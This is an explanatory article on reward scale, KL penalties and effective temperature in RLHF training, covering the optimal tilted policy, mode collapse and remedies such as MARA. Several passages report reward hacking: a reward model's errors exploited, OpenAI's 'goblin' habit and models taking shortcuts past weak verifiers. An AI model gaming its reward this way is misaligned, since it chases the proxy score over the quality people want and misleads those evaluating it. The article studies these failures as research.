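# Reward Scale, Temperature and Sharpness as Hidden Safety Hyperparameters

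## What are reward scale, temperature and sharpness?

Developers train and steer AI models with rewards, which are numbers that score how good an output is. Reward scale is the typical size of the differences between those scores. Temperature is mainly used here to mean how strongly a model responds to those differences, with a lower temperature meaning a stronger response. Sharpness is how concentrated the model's probability is on the highest-scoring outputs. Enlarging the rewards acts like lowering the temperature, and both make the model sharper. Most of the research concerns language models, but image generators and models that design molecules raise the same issues.

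Suppose two teams start from the same language model, the same prompts and the same reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The first team trains on the original scores. The second multiplies every score by four, perhaps to suit training code written for larger numbers, and changes nothing else. Both sets of scores rank all responses identically, but the trained models differ. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, and the first team's model, once fully trained, gives the higher-scoring one at odds of 3 to 1. In the second team's model, the odds are 3 to the fourth power, or 81 to 1. That may be an improvement if the scores are right. If the gap between the scores comes from a flaw in the reward model, multiplying by four trains that flaw in far more deeply. And if both responses were good, the second team's model now almost never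 gives one of them.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The rewards in this example come from a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then train it further on example responses written by people. The resulting model usually serves as the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs.

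Next the developers collect comparisons, since people find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. An example in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered with Jacob Zuma's name alone; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The participant preferred the longer answer. From many such choices the developers train the reward model, typically a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that returns a single number. They fit it with a formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

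P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses, r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, people should choose each response half the time. If the scores differ by 1, people should choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

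The last stage trains the policy to earn high scores, with a restraint. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight on the KL penalty, β, is called the KL coefficient. The penalty restrains the policy because the reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained only to maximize its score could drift a long way to exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many implementations apply the penalty at every token but give the reward once, at the end of the response, so a single reward has to offset a penalty summed over the whole text.

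This objective explains the difference between the two teams. If r is the reward and D is the divergence, then 4r − βD = 4(r − (β/4)D), so the policy that maximizes 4r − βD also maximizes r − (β/4)D. The team that enlarged its scores therefore unintentionally trained with a quarter of the penalty. The optimum depends on the KL coefficient and the reward scale only through their ratio, which is called the effective temperature.

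In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a verifier instead of human comparisons. The verifier checks the answer or runs the code and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A reward can also guide a model's output without changing its weights. Best-of-n draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward, while reward-guided decoding uses the reward to shift the probability of each next token as the model writes. In all these cases, someone still has to decide how much a difference in reward should count.

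### Scores without a zero

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the gaps between those scores nor the predicted choices. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, write the altered score as r(x, y) + C(x), where C is any function of the prompt, and note that the training objective is the same for every C. So a score of 7 for an answer about cooking and 2 for an answer about tax law does not show that the cooking answer is better.

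The constant C(x) doesn't affect policy training either, as long as training scores whole responses, because every response to the prompt gets the same bonus. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fails when training scores the intermediate steps of an answer, because the shift then depends on the step, carries over into later steps and affects how training values them. Wang and colleagues point out that any nonlinear transformation of the reward is also sensitive to C(x). A cap at 5, for example, might lower the rewards of every good answer to one prompt and change none for another, only because the prompts have different zero points. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which adds a penalty on the squared sum of the rewards to the reward model's training so that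 the scores settle around zero.

The spread of the scores is less arbitrary than their level. Multiplying every score by four would raise the predicted preference for a response that originally scored 1 point higher from 73% to 98%, which the comparison data would contradict. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that where Bradley-Terry scores fit the choice probabilities perfectly, they are unique up to an added constant. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a model in which random noise enters each comparison, with the scale of that noise set to one. The unit of reward is therefore the scale of this noise, which reflects how inconsistent human judgments are.

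The size of a reward gap depends on more than how much better one response is. Liu and colleagues discuss a refinement in which each annotator has a reliability number that multiplies the reward gap inside the sigmoid. If that number were halved for every annotator, an ordinary reward model fitted to their choices would show gaps half as large, even though the responses had not changed. A wide gap may mean that one response is much better, or only that people agree consistently about something minor, such as formatting. If every annotator prefers the same response in a pair, the fit keeps improving however far apart the two scores move, so the final gap also depends on when training stops and on what limits the scores.

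Because of this, researchers often normalize rewards. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, a 2026 paper on attacks against reward models and other text scorers, ran the initial model over all the training prompts to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores, then used these to put the rewards on a common scale. Even when a verifier gives only 0 or 1, the spread of its rewards depends on how often the model solves the problem. The standard deviation is 0.5 on a problem the model solves half the time and about 0.1 on one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

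### Three settings called temperature

The term "temperature" comes from physics, where a system moves among many states when hot and settles into the few with the lowest energy when cold. In work on rewards, it refers to at least three different settings.

Effective temperature is the KL coefficient divided by the reward scale. It acts during training and has a lasting effect on the model's weights. Some papers use "temperature" for the coefficient alone. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), for instance, introduces β as "a temperature parameter". This is harmless if the reward scale is fixed, but β alone is not enough to compare temperatures across different reward scales. For example, a β of 0.1 on scores with a standard deviation of 1 gives the same effective temperature as a β of 0.4 on scores with a standard deviation of 4.

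Soft best-of-n is a variant of best-of-n that draws several responses from a model and picks one at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. It doesn't change the model's weights. An inverse temperature, λ, controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and at very large λ the method nearly always returns the highest-scoring response, so a high λ means a low temperature. Reward scale also matters here, because multiplying the scores by four has the same effect as multiplying λ by four.

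Sampling temperature is the setting that language model users are most likely to have seen. Before choosing each token, the program divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the tokens the model already favors, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. At zero, the model always gives its most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. The calculation doesn't involve reward. Raising the temperature is therefore a poor fix for a model that training has made too sharp, because it makes every unlikely token more likely, including the bad ones. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) has a "temperature coefficient" in its training objective and uses greedy decoding in its evaluation, but the two are unrelated.

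Sharpness here describes a model's outputs. Researchers also call regions of a model's parameter space sharp or flat, and a region is flat if small changes to the parameters barely alter the expected reward.

### Reward hacking and mode collapse

Training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that only approximates the true reward, which is the quality people want. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models can pick up labeling artifacts and unintended biases from their large, noisy datasets. Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits such errors to raise the proxy reward while the true reward stagnates or falls.

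*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a mild and well-documented case. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had meant to reward the broader personality, but creature words were an easy way to earn the reward, and the habit then spread to responses outside that personality.

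Mode collapse happens when a model concentrates its outputs on a few answers even though others are just as good. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) produced it with a small task in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They asked a language model with 3 billion parameters for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Most runs reached nearly the full reward. But with ordinary KL-regularized training, across several values of β, all but one run ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favored. The reward scored each answer correctly but had no term for variety, so a model that always answers 1 gets as much reward as one that alternates.

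Ordinary evaluation easily misses mode collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes that no measure of single outputs can detect it, because each output is good on its own. Detecting it requires looking at many outputs together. The problem also occurs outside toy tasks. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models, when asked for a random draw, collapsed to one answer even though they could describe the requested distribution correctly. The collapse worsened after every stage of post-training.

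So collapse can occur without hacking, and there is some evidence that hacking can occur without collapse. Çağatan and Akgün trained small models to summarize text, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the outputs. In the 1-billion-parameter model, entropy rose in the runs that over-optimized the reward model and fell in the stable ones. This is only a correlation, as they acknowledge, and the training itself rewarded entropy, but the model still exploited its reward while its outputs grew more random. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also treats the two problems separately. It reports that repeating the RLHF cycle can reduce hacking, but that falling diversity continues to limit what further training achieves.

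Unlike reward hacking, collapse can occur even when the reward has no errors. A low effective temperature can worsen both, which is why they often occur together. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book on image generators and related systems, lists lower diversity and a greater risk of reward hacking among the effects of a small β.

### Why these hyperparameters are hidden

A hyperparameter is a setting that developers fix before training, such as the size of each update, whereas training adjusts the model's parameters. The KL coefficient, β, is an ordinary hyperparameter. Papers commonly report it, but Liu and colleagues call it τ, Wang and colleagues call it γ, and Kim and colleagues call it α. Reward scale affects the result as much, but often nobody chooses it. It depends on how consistent the annotators were, how the reward model was trained and any normalization the software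 applies by default. A reader who knows β but not the reward scale cannot work out the effective temperature.

Reward model benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order, so they usually don't reveal the reward scale. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress that accuracy depends only on the ranking, not on how far apart the scores are. Multiplying every score by four makes their variance sixteen times as large but doesn't change accuracy.

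## Why does multiplying the reward change the trained model?

The training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, and it has an exact solution. Training runs move toward that solution but rarely reach it, so it describes the target of training better than the finished model.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives response y, and π(y) the probability under the policy in training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. The whole objective is therefore the average, over the same responses, of

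r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)))

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. Its values are never negative, but they don't sum to 1. Let Z be their sum over all responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is

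β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Therefore, π* is the unique best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof for any reward with an upper limit, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability.

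Researchers call π* the tilted policy because it shifts the reference policy's probabilities toward responses with high rewards. Any response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability under π*. Language models rarely give a token zero probability, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that the probability of a whole sequence can still be astronomically small.

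Multiplying every reward by c changes the exponent from r/β to cr/β, which is the same as dividing β by c. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), a paper that applies statistical physics to language models, divides the penalty's weight by the reward scale at the start and works only with the ratio.

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the tilted weights are 0.6, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 2.15, gives the optimal policy's probabilities. Multiplying the rewards by 4 changes the weights to 0.6, about 16.4 and about 298.

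| | Reference policy | Optimum, original rewards | Optimum, rewards × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Probability of B | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.052 |
| Probability of C | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.946 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
| KL divergence from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.30 | 2.02 |

Using the original rewards with β = 0.25 would also give the last column. Entropy rises at first because the rewards favor responses that the reference policy rarely gave, then falls as probability concentrates on C.

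Even when the reward has a fixed range, β alone doesn't determine the result of training. If a verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the optimal policy's odds of passing are e^(1/β) times the reference policy's. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% pass rate takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and about 0.455 if it passes half the time. If it already passes 90% of the time, β has to be infinite, which means no training. Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target pass rate, estimate the current one from a batch of samples, and calculate β from them.

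### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted policy as the result of applying Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. The reference policy is the prior, a distribution over texts before anyone has judged them. The factor e^(r/β) is the evidence for each text, and the tilted policy is the posterior, the distribution after the update.

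The reward could be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Take two texts that the reference policy writes equally often, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 of being inoffensive. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 1, the optimal policy writes the first text twice as often as the second, as Bayes' rule requires. With β = 0.25, or with rewards four times as large, it writes the first text 16 times as often as the second. That ratio would be correct if four independent judges had each given the same probabilities. With only one judge, the update counts any error in its score four times.

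The same reasoning gives a natural unit for rewards from human comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer a response that scores one point higher at odds of e to 1. If the reference policy produces both responses equally often and β = 1, the optimal policy produces them at the same odds. Practical values of β are much lower. In the post-training course lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert cites a fixed β of 0.05 in the open-source training code open-instruct. With unnormalized Bradley-Terry scores, that value would raise the optimal policy's odds for a one-point gap to e^20, or about 485 million to 1, although more than a quarter of people would have chosen the other response.

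The Bayesian reading also distinguishes defining the wrong target distribution from approximating a good one badly. Effective temperature is part of the target, while the learning rate and the length of training affect the approximation. Korbak and colleagues concede that the reading has so far offered limited help with choosing hyperparameters such as β. It also does not yet explain why the average reward in RLHF has been observed to grow roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

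### The precedent of soft actor-critic

Researchers who train robots ran into the reward scale problem earlier. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm from 2018, maximizes reward plus a temperature α times the policy's entropy, so the robot keeps trying different actions. When the number of actions N is finite, entropy equals log N minus the policy's KL divergence from a uniform distribution. The entropy bonus is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy picks every action equally often, and α corresponds to β.

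The original paper, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), had no separate α. It set the balance between reward and entropy through the reward scale, which it describes as the inverse of the temperature. On a simulated walking task, a policy trained with small rewards stayed close to uniform and made little use of the reward. Large rewards made the policy learn quickly at first, but it then became nearly deterministic, stopped exploring and settled on a poor solution. The best value varied by task, and reward scale was the only hyperparameter the researchers found they had to tune.

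*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) automated the choice of temperature, α. It notes that a fixed temperature is hard to get right even for a single task, because the rewards grow as the policy improves. Instead, the user sets a minimum for the average entropy, and the algorithm raises α when the policy is too deterministic and lowers it when the policy is too random. Multiplying all the rewards by four would require an α about four times higher to keep the same entropy. The method worked well on all the paper's benchmark tasks without separate tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes automatic tuning as the usual practice in modern versions, but adds that safety-critical uses may call for a more conservative entropy target.

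RLHF for language models began with a similar device. Lambert recounts that the first paper on it, from 2019, set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller to adjust β. The controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds ended up with the same divergence, which made them comparable. Such a controller would also compensate for a reward scale four times too large, although at 2% per update it would need about 70 updates. Developers later went back to a small fixed β, which doesn't correct for accidental changes in reward scale, and the widely used TRL library removed its adaptive controller.

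### Where real training departs from the formula

The equivalence between reward scale and β is exact for the optimum. During training, a larger reward also makes the updates larger, and at the very start this is its only effect.

Suppose the policy for responses A, B and C has one adjustable score per response, which a softmax turns into probabilities, and training follows the exact gradient. The first update then raises each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage, here its reward minus the average reward of 0.5. This gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for B and 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for C. Their scores rise equally, so B stays three times as likely as C, even though C has the higher reward. At the optimum for β = 1, however, the two are almost equally likely, and with fourfold rewards C is 18 times as likely as B. β does not affect the first update, because the gradient of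 the KL penalty is zero while the policy equals the reference policy. Quadrupling the rewards therefore quadruples the step, just as quadrupling the learning rate would. The reward scale starts to act as an inverse temperature only once the policy has moved far enough from the reference for the penalty's gradient to be significant, which may never happen in a run that stops early.

The effect also depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the rewards by four is equivalent to keeping the original rewards, dividing β by four and multiplying the learning rate by four. AdamW, a common optimizer, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size, which mostly cancels the larger step and leaves only the change in effective temperature. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than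 a set limit, also cancels part of the increase, because larger rewards produce longer gradients that exceed the limit more often.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests such choices in 910 training runs. The researchers varied the learning rate, removed gradient clipping, replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, added a KL penalty with β = 1, and divided each advantage by the standard deviation of its group of attempts. They measured how many successful groups a run needed to learn. With both the KL penalty and the division, runs needed about as many as with neither. That fits the equivalence, because dividing by a standard deviation below 1 enlarges the reward signal and so offsets a larger β. However, the models had at most 85 million parameters, and the researchers chose β = 1 as a stress test, far above the usual values.

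Some RLHF algorithms train a second network, the value network, to predict the reward that a partial response will earn, and use its predictions to compute the policy's advantages. If the rewards are four times as large, the value network has to learn targets four times as large, and its squared errors start out about 16 times as large. The advantages are noisy until it has learned the larger targets. Dividing β by four instead would not cause this problem. If the software divides the rewards by their standard deviation before training, multiplying them by four has no effect, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty relative to the normalized rewards.

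Even with exact gradients and a good starting model, training can take a very long time to reach a nearly optimal policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) constructs a problem in which the starting model gives an optimal response at least about one time in six. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind most RLHF methods, first drives the probability of that response almost to zero, even as the average reward keeps rising. It then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak to allow a nearly optimal final policy, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the probability has collapsed. The example is artificial and has a single prompt. Huang and colleagues expect the effect to persist in realistic training, but their theorem doesn't prove this.

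The proposed remedy is to reset the reference policy repeatedly to the latest policy, which allows a strong penalty at every stage. Resets also lower the effective temperature. If each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after k stages is proportional to π_ref e^(kr/β), where π_ref is the original reference policy. A single stage with β/k would give the same policy, so more resets make the final model sharper even if β never changes.

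*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two approaches experimentally. The first kept the original reference policy and used β/i in stage i, while the second kept β fixed and reset the reference policy after each stage. In theory, both have the same optimum at every stage. Lowering β in steps clearly beat a fixed β without resets, but resetting the reference policy worked even better. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy near the region where the reward model was reliable in the previous stage. Two runs with the same theoretical effective temperature can therefore produce different models.

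### Training without a KL penalty

Developers of reasoning models often set β to zero. The optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and multiplying the rewards no longer changes the optimum. Korbak and colleagues stress that this concentration doesn't come from errors in the reward or from poor exploration.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, many responses tie for the highest reward, and setting β to a tiny value is very different from setting it to zero. In one of Dymetman's examples, a model gives three correct answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the remaining probability goes to wrong answers. As β approaches zero, the optimal probabilities of the correct answers approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which preserves their original proportions. At exactly zero, a policy that always gives the first correct answer scores just as well as one that keeps these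 proportions.

The training process then limits sharpening. Training starts from the reference policy and ends after a finite number of steps. Many algorithms compare each attempt with others at the same problem, so once every attempt passes, the advantages are zero and training on that problem no longer changes the policy. Clipping rules limit how far one batch can move a token's probability, but the next batch starts from the new value, so they don't limit the total change over the run. The policy also learns from its own samples, which favors solutions it already gives fairly often. *RL's Razor*, a 2026 study that Lambert cites, found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those close to the original in KL divergence. Developers have no setting that strengthens this tendency.

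A small KL penalty can affect the final model even if it is removed during training. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes two ways of training a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries. In one, which had no KL penalty, the policy's entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. In the other, the KL coefficient β was 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and then zero. Entropy fell only to 0.20, the model kept learning past step 100, and its final accuracy was about 2% better. Both configurations finished with the same objective, so the difference must come from the earlier part of training.

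In 2026, several prominent training recipes have no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes removing this penalty from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Its formula still contains a β, set to 2, but this β limits the mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Huang and colleagues argue that Moonshot's 2025 methods still implicitly hold each update near the latest policy. That keeps single steps small, but it doesn't keep the finished model close to the starting one.

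In *Tmax* (2026), an open recipe for models that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, according to Lambert, who worked on it. The final recipe therefore uses β = 0. The team's runs often collapsed after 300 steps. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, larger groups of attempts and more reliable infrastructure made training more stable. Reducing infrastructure noise alone could extend a smooth run to 1,000 steps. These collapses are a different problem from a gradual loss of variety, but they help explain why developers now pay more attention to the gap between the policy that generates the samples and the policy in training than to distance from the starting model.

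Lambert justifies dropping the penalty mainly on the grounds that verifiers are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. This reasoning applies only where the verifier is sound. In *Tmax*, the trained model's score on one benchmark rose from 59.8% to 65.6% when the team used a language model to check and repair the training tasks. The team thinks this is probably because weak verifiers had let the model take shortcuts. With β at zero, no term in the objective discourages a model from using such a shortcut once it has found one.

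## Why does strong reward optimization reduce diversity?

Strong optimization turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. The tilted policy shows how. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the constant Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, and GX-Chen and colleagues build their analysis of mode collapse on what remains:

log(π*(y) / π*(y′)) = log(π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′)) / β

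At the optimum, the log odds of two responses are their log odds under the reference policy plus their reward gap divided by β.

### When rewards differ

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response about 1.1 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the factor is 2.7. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, so the policy effectively never gives the other response. This happens even if the 0.1 gap is only noise in the reward model.

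The losing response does keep a nonzero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, because if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the optimum does too. The proof is sound, but nonzero probability is a very weak test for diversity, since a response with a probability of 10^−43 will never be sampled in practice.

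Rewards can also pull against the reference policy. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reward has two peaks. One is worth 0.75 and has a log probability of about −4.05 under the reference policy. The other is worth 1.0 but is rarer, at about −5.95. The optimum gives both equally often when the reward gap equals β times the gap in log probability, so

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

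Above this value the optimum favors the common peak, and below it the better one. The simulated policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Both peaks stay common only in a narrow range of β. The better peak leads by less than 2 to 1 at β = 0.10, but by about ten billion to 1 at β = 0.01. The range also moves with the reward scale, so multiplying the rewards by four moves the switch to a β of about 0.53.

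### When correct answers tie

When a verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, the reward cancels out of the ratio between any two correct answers' probabilities, so the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio. If the reference policy gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, makes wrong answers rarer but leaves this ratio unchanged.

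Reversing the KL penalty doesn't change this. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), has a reputation for seeking a single mode, and the reversed form, KL(π_ref ‖ π), for covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under the reversed penalty is βπ_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1, so two answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds. In the ICLR version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude that under common settings both forms tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

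An entropy bonus changes the odds between answers with equal reward. If training adds a bonus with weight η to the usual KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) e^(r/(β+η)). When η equals β, reference odds of 9 to 1 between two such answers become 3 to 1. However, the reward also counts for half as much, so wrong answers become more common too.

When correct answers tie for the highest reward, the variety that remains depends on the reference policy. In Dymetman's five-output example, the reference policy gives the three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. As β approaches zero, the entropy approaches 1.05 nats, close to the 1.10 nats of three equally likely answers. If the reference policy instead gave one correct answer 45% of the time, another 0.5% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise, the limit would give the common correct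 answer 99% of the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues would call that second target collapsed, whereas Dymetman treats the limit as the ideal because, of all policies that always pass, it is closest to the reference policy. They agree on the mathematics, but GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to have a high probability, while Dymetman wants to preserve the original model's proportions.

Under Dymetman's standard, the ideal limit lies at a KL divergence of −log A from the reference policy, where A is the reference policy's pass rate. That is 0.69 nats if the reference policy passes half the time and 2.30 nats if it passes one time in ten. For a policy that always passes, any divergence beyond this amount is exactly its distance from the ideal limit. A policy that always gives the first of the three correct answers is 2.30 nats from the reference policy, which is 1.61 nats more than the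 0.69 needed to always pass. A lower target pass rate requires less divergence, with an increase from 50% to 90% taking only 0.37 nats.

With a pass-or-fail reward, every correct answer is also at least as likely at the optimum as it was before training. Even the answer that started at 0.5% rises to 1.1%. Real training often makes some correct answers less likely, so the optimum can't fully explain the loss of diversity.

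### Why training loses more than the optimum does

GX-Chen and colleagues' "1 or 2" task shows the discrepancy. Qwen2.5-3B received the same reward for either number, so the optimal policy would have kept the two in their original proportion. Instead, nearly every ordinary run collapsed to one number. Some collapsed to 2, which the original model was less likely to generate, and no value of β makes that outcome optimal.

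Dymetman's explanation is that a model may be unable to represent the ideal limit and must then trade variety against its pass rate. A small β favors the pass rate. In the five-output example, one candidate policy passes 93% of the time and nearly keeps the ideal proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. Calculating the objective for both shows that the concentrated policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

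In a separate example, training drives a model to a few answers in this way. The outputs are the 27 sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier passes the nine whose last token equals the first. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before, so the last token can't depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The other six valid sequences, whose middle token differs from the first and last, would have about 49% of the probability in the ideal limit.

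The bigram model's short memory accounts for only part of this loss. The model can pass every time only if the middle token identifies the first, which limits it to at most three valid sequences. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 still scores higher on the objective than 000 alone, because it passes just as often and is closer to the reference policy, but gradient ascent did not find it. Dymetman also reports that a model able to represent the ideal limit still collapses at small β when training starts from the reference policy. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, so the path of training matters as well as its target.

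Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make the path their main explanation. They consider a policy with one adjustable score per outcome and exact gradients of the average reward. If p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage, the log odds of outcomes i and j change at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

A policy samples common outcomes more often and so reinforces them more often. If two correct answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other.

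Suppose a model answers 1 with probability 0.3, answers 2 with probability 0.2, and otherwise gives an invalid answer. The odds of 1 against 2 start at 1.5. Solving the equation for this case gives odds of about 4.8 when 99% of answers are valid, and about 13 when 99.9% are. The optimum under a KL penalty would keep the odds at 1.5.

Sinha and colleagues go further and say that collapse is inevitable regardless of exploration, entropy bonus or KL penalty. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because its objective contains only the average reward. With a KL penalty in the same idealized setting, the reward and penalty gradients cancel at the tilted policy, which keeps the reference policy's odds between equally rewarded outcomes. Equal rewards also don't cause collapse by themselves. If every outcome earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and exact gradients would leave the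 policy unchanged. For collapse to occur, some outcomes must earn less than others, or noise from finite samples must break the tie.

Without that overreach, the accounts are compatible. With graded scores from a reward model, a low effective temperature makes the target narrow, so even perfect training would lose variety. With tied rewards, the target can be varied, but training can still converge on a few answers, either because the model can't represent the target or because common answers get more reinforcement during training. A larger β helps in the first case by widening the target and in the second by keeping the policy closer to it.

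The model's limited flexibility also matters to a dispute about the direction of the KL penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the choice of divergence as a neglected remedy for falling success over many attempts, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that β, the rewards and the reference policy matter more. The latter argument assumes a model flexible enough to match its target. In Dymetman's bigram example, the model isn't flexible enough, and a policy fitted to cover the ideal limit stayed far more varied than the one trained with the usual objective, but it passed only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference policy's 35%.

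### Adjusting the reward to keep variety

If the target is too narrow, developers can change the rewards so that the same training method has a broader one. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It takes a batch of responses and a threshold for a good score. Among the responses at or above the threshold, it picks as an anchor, z, the one with the highest probability under the reference policy. Every good response y then gets the reward

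r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. The bonus for a rare good response cancels the anchor's higher probability under the reference policy, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the five-output example with β = 0.1, the anchor is the answer with reference probability 0.22, and it keeps its reward of 1. The answers with reference probabilities 0.18 and 0.10 get rewards of about 1.02 and 1.08, and the optimal policy then produces all three equally often.

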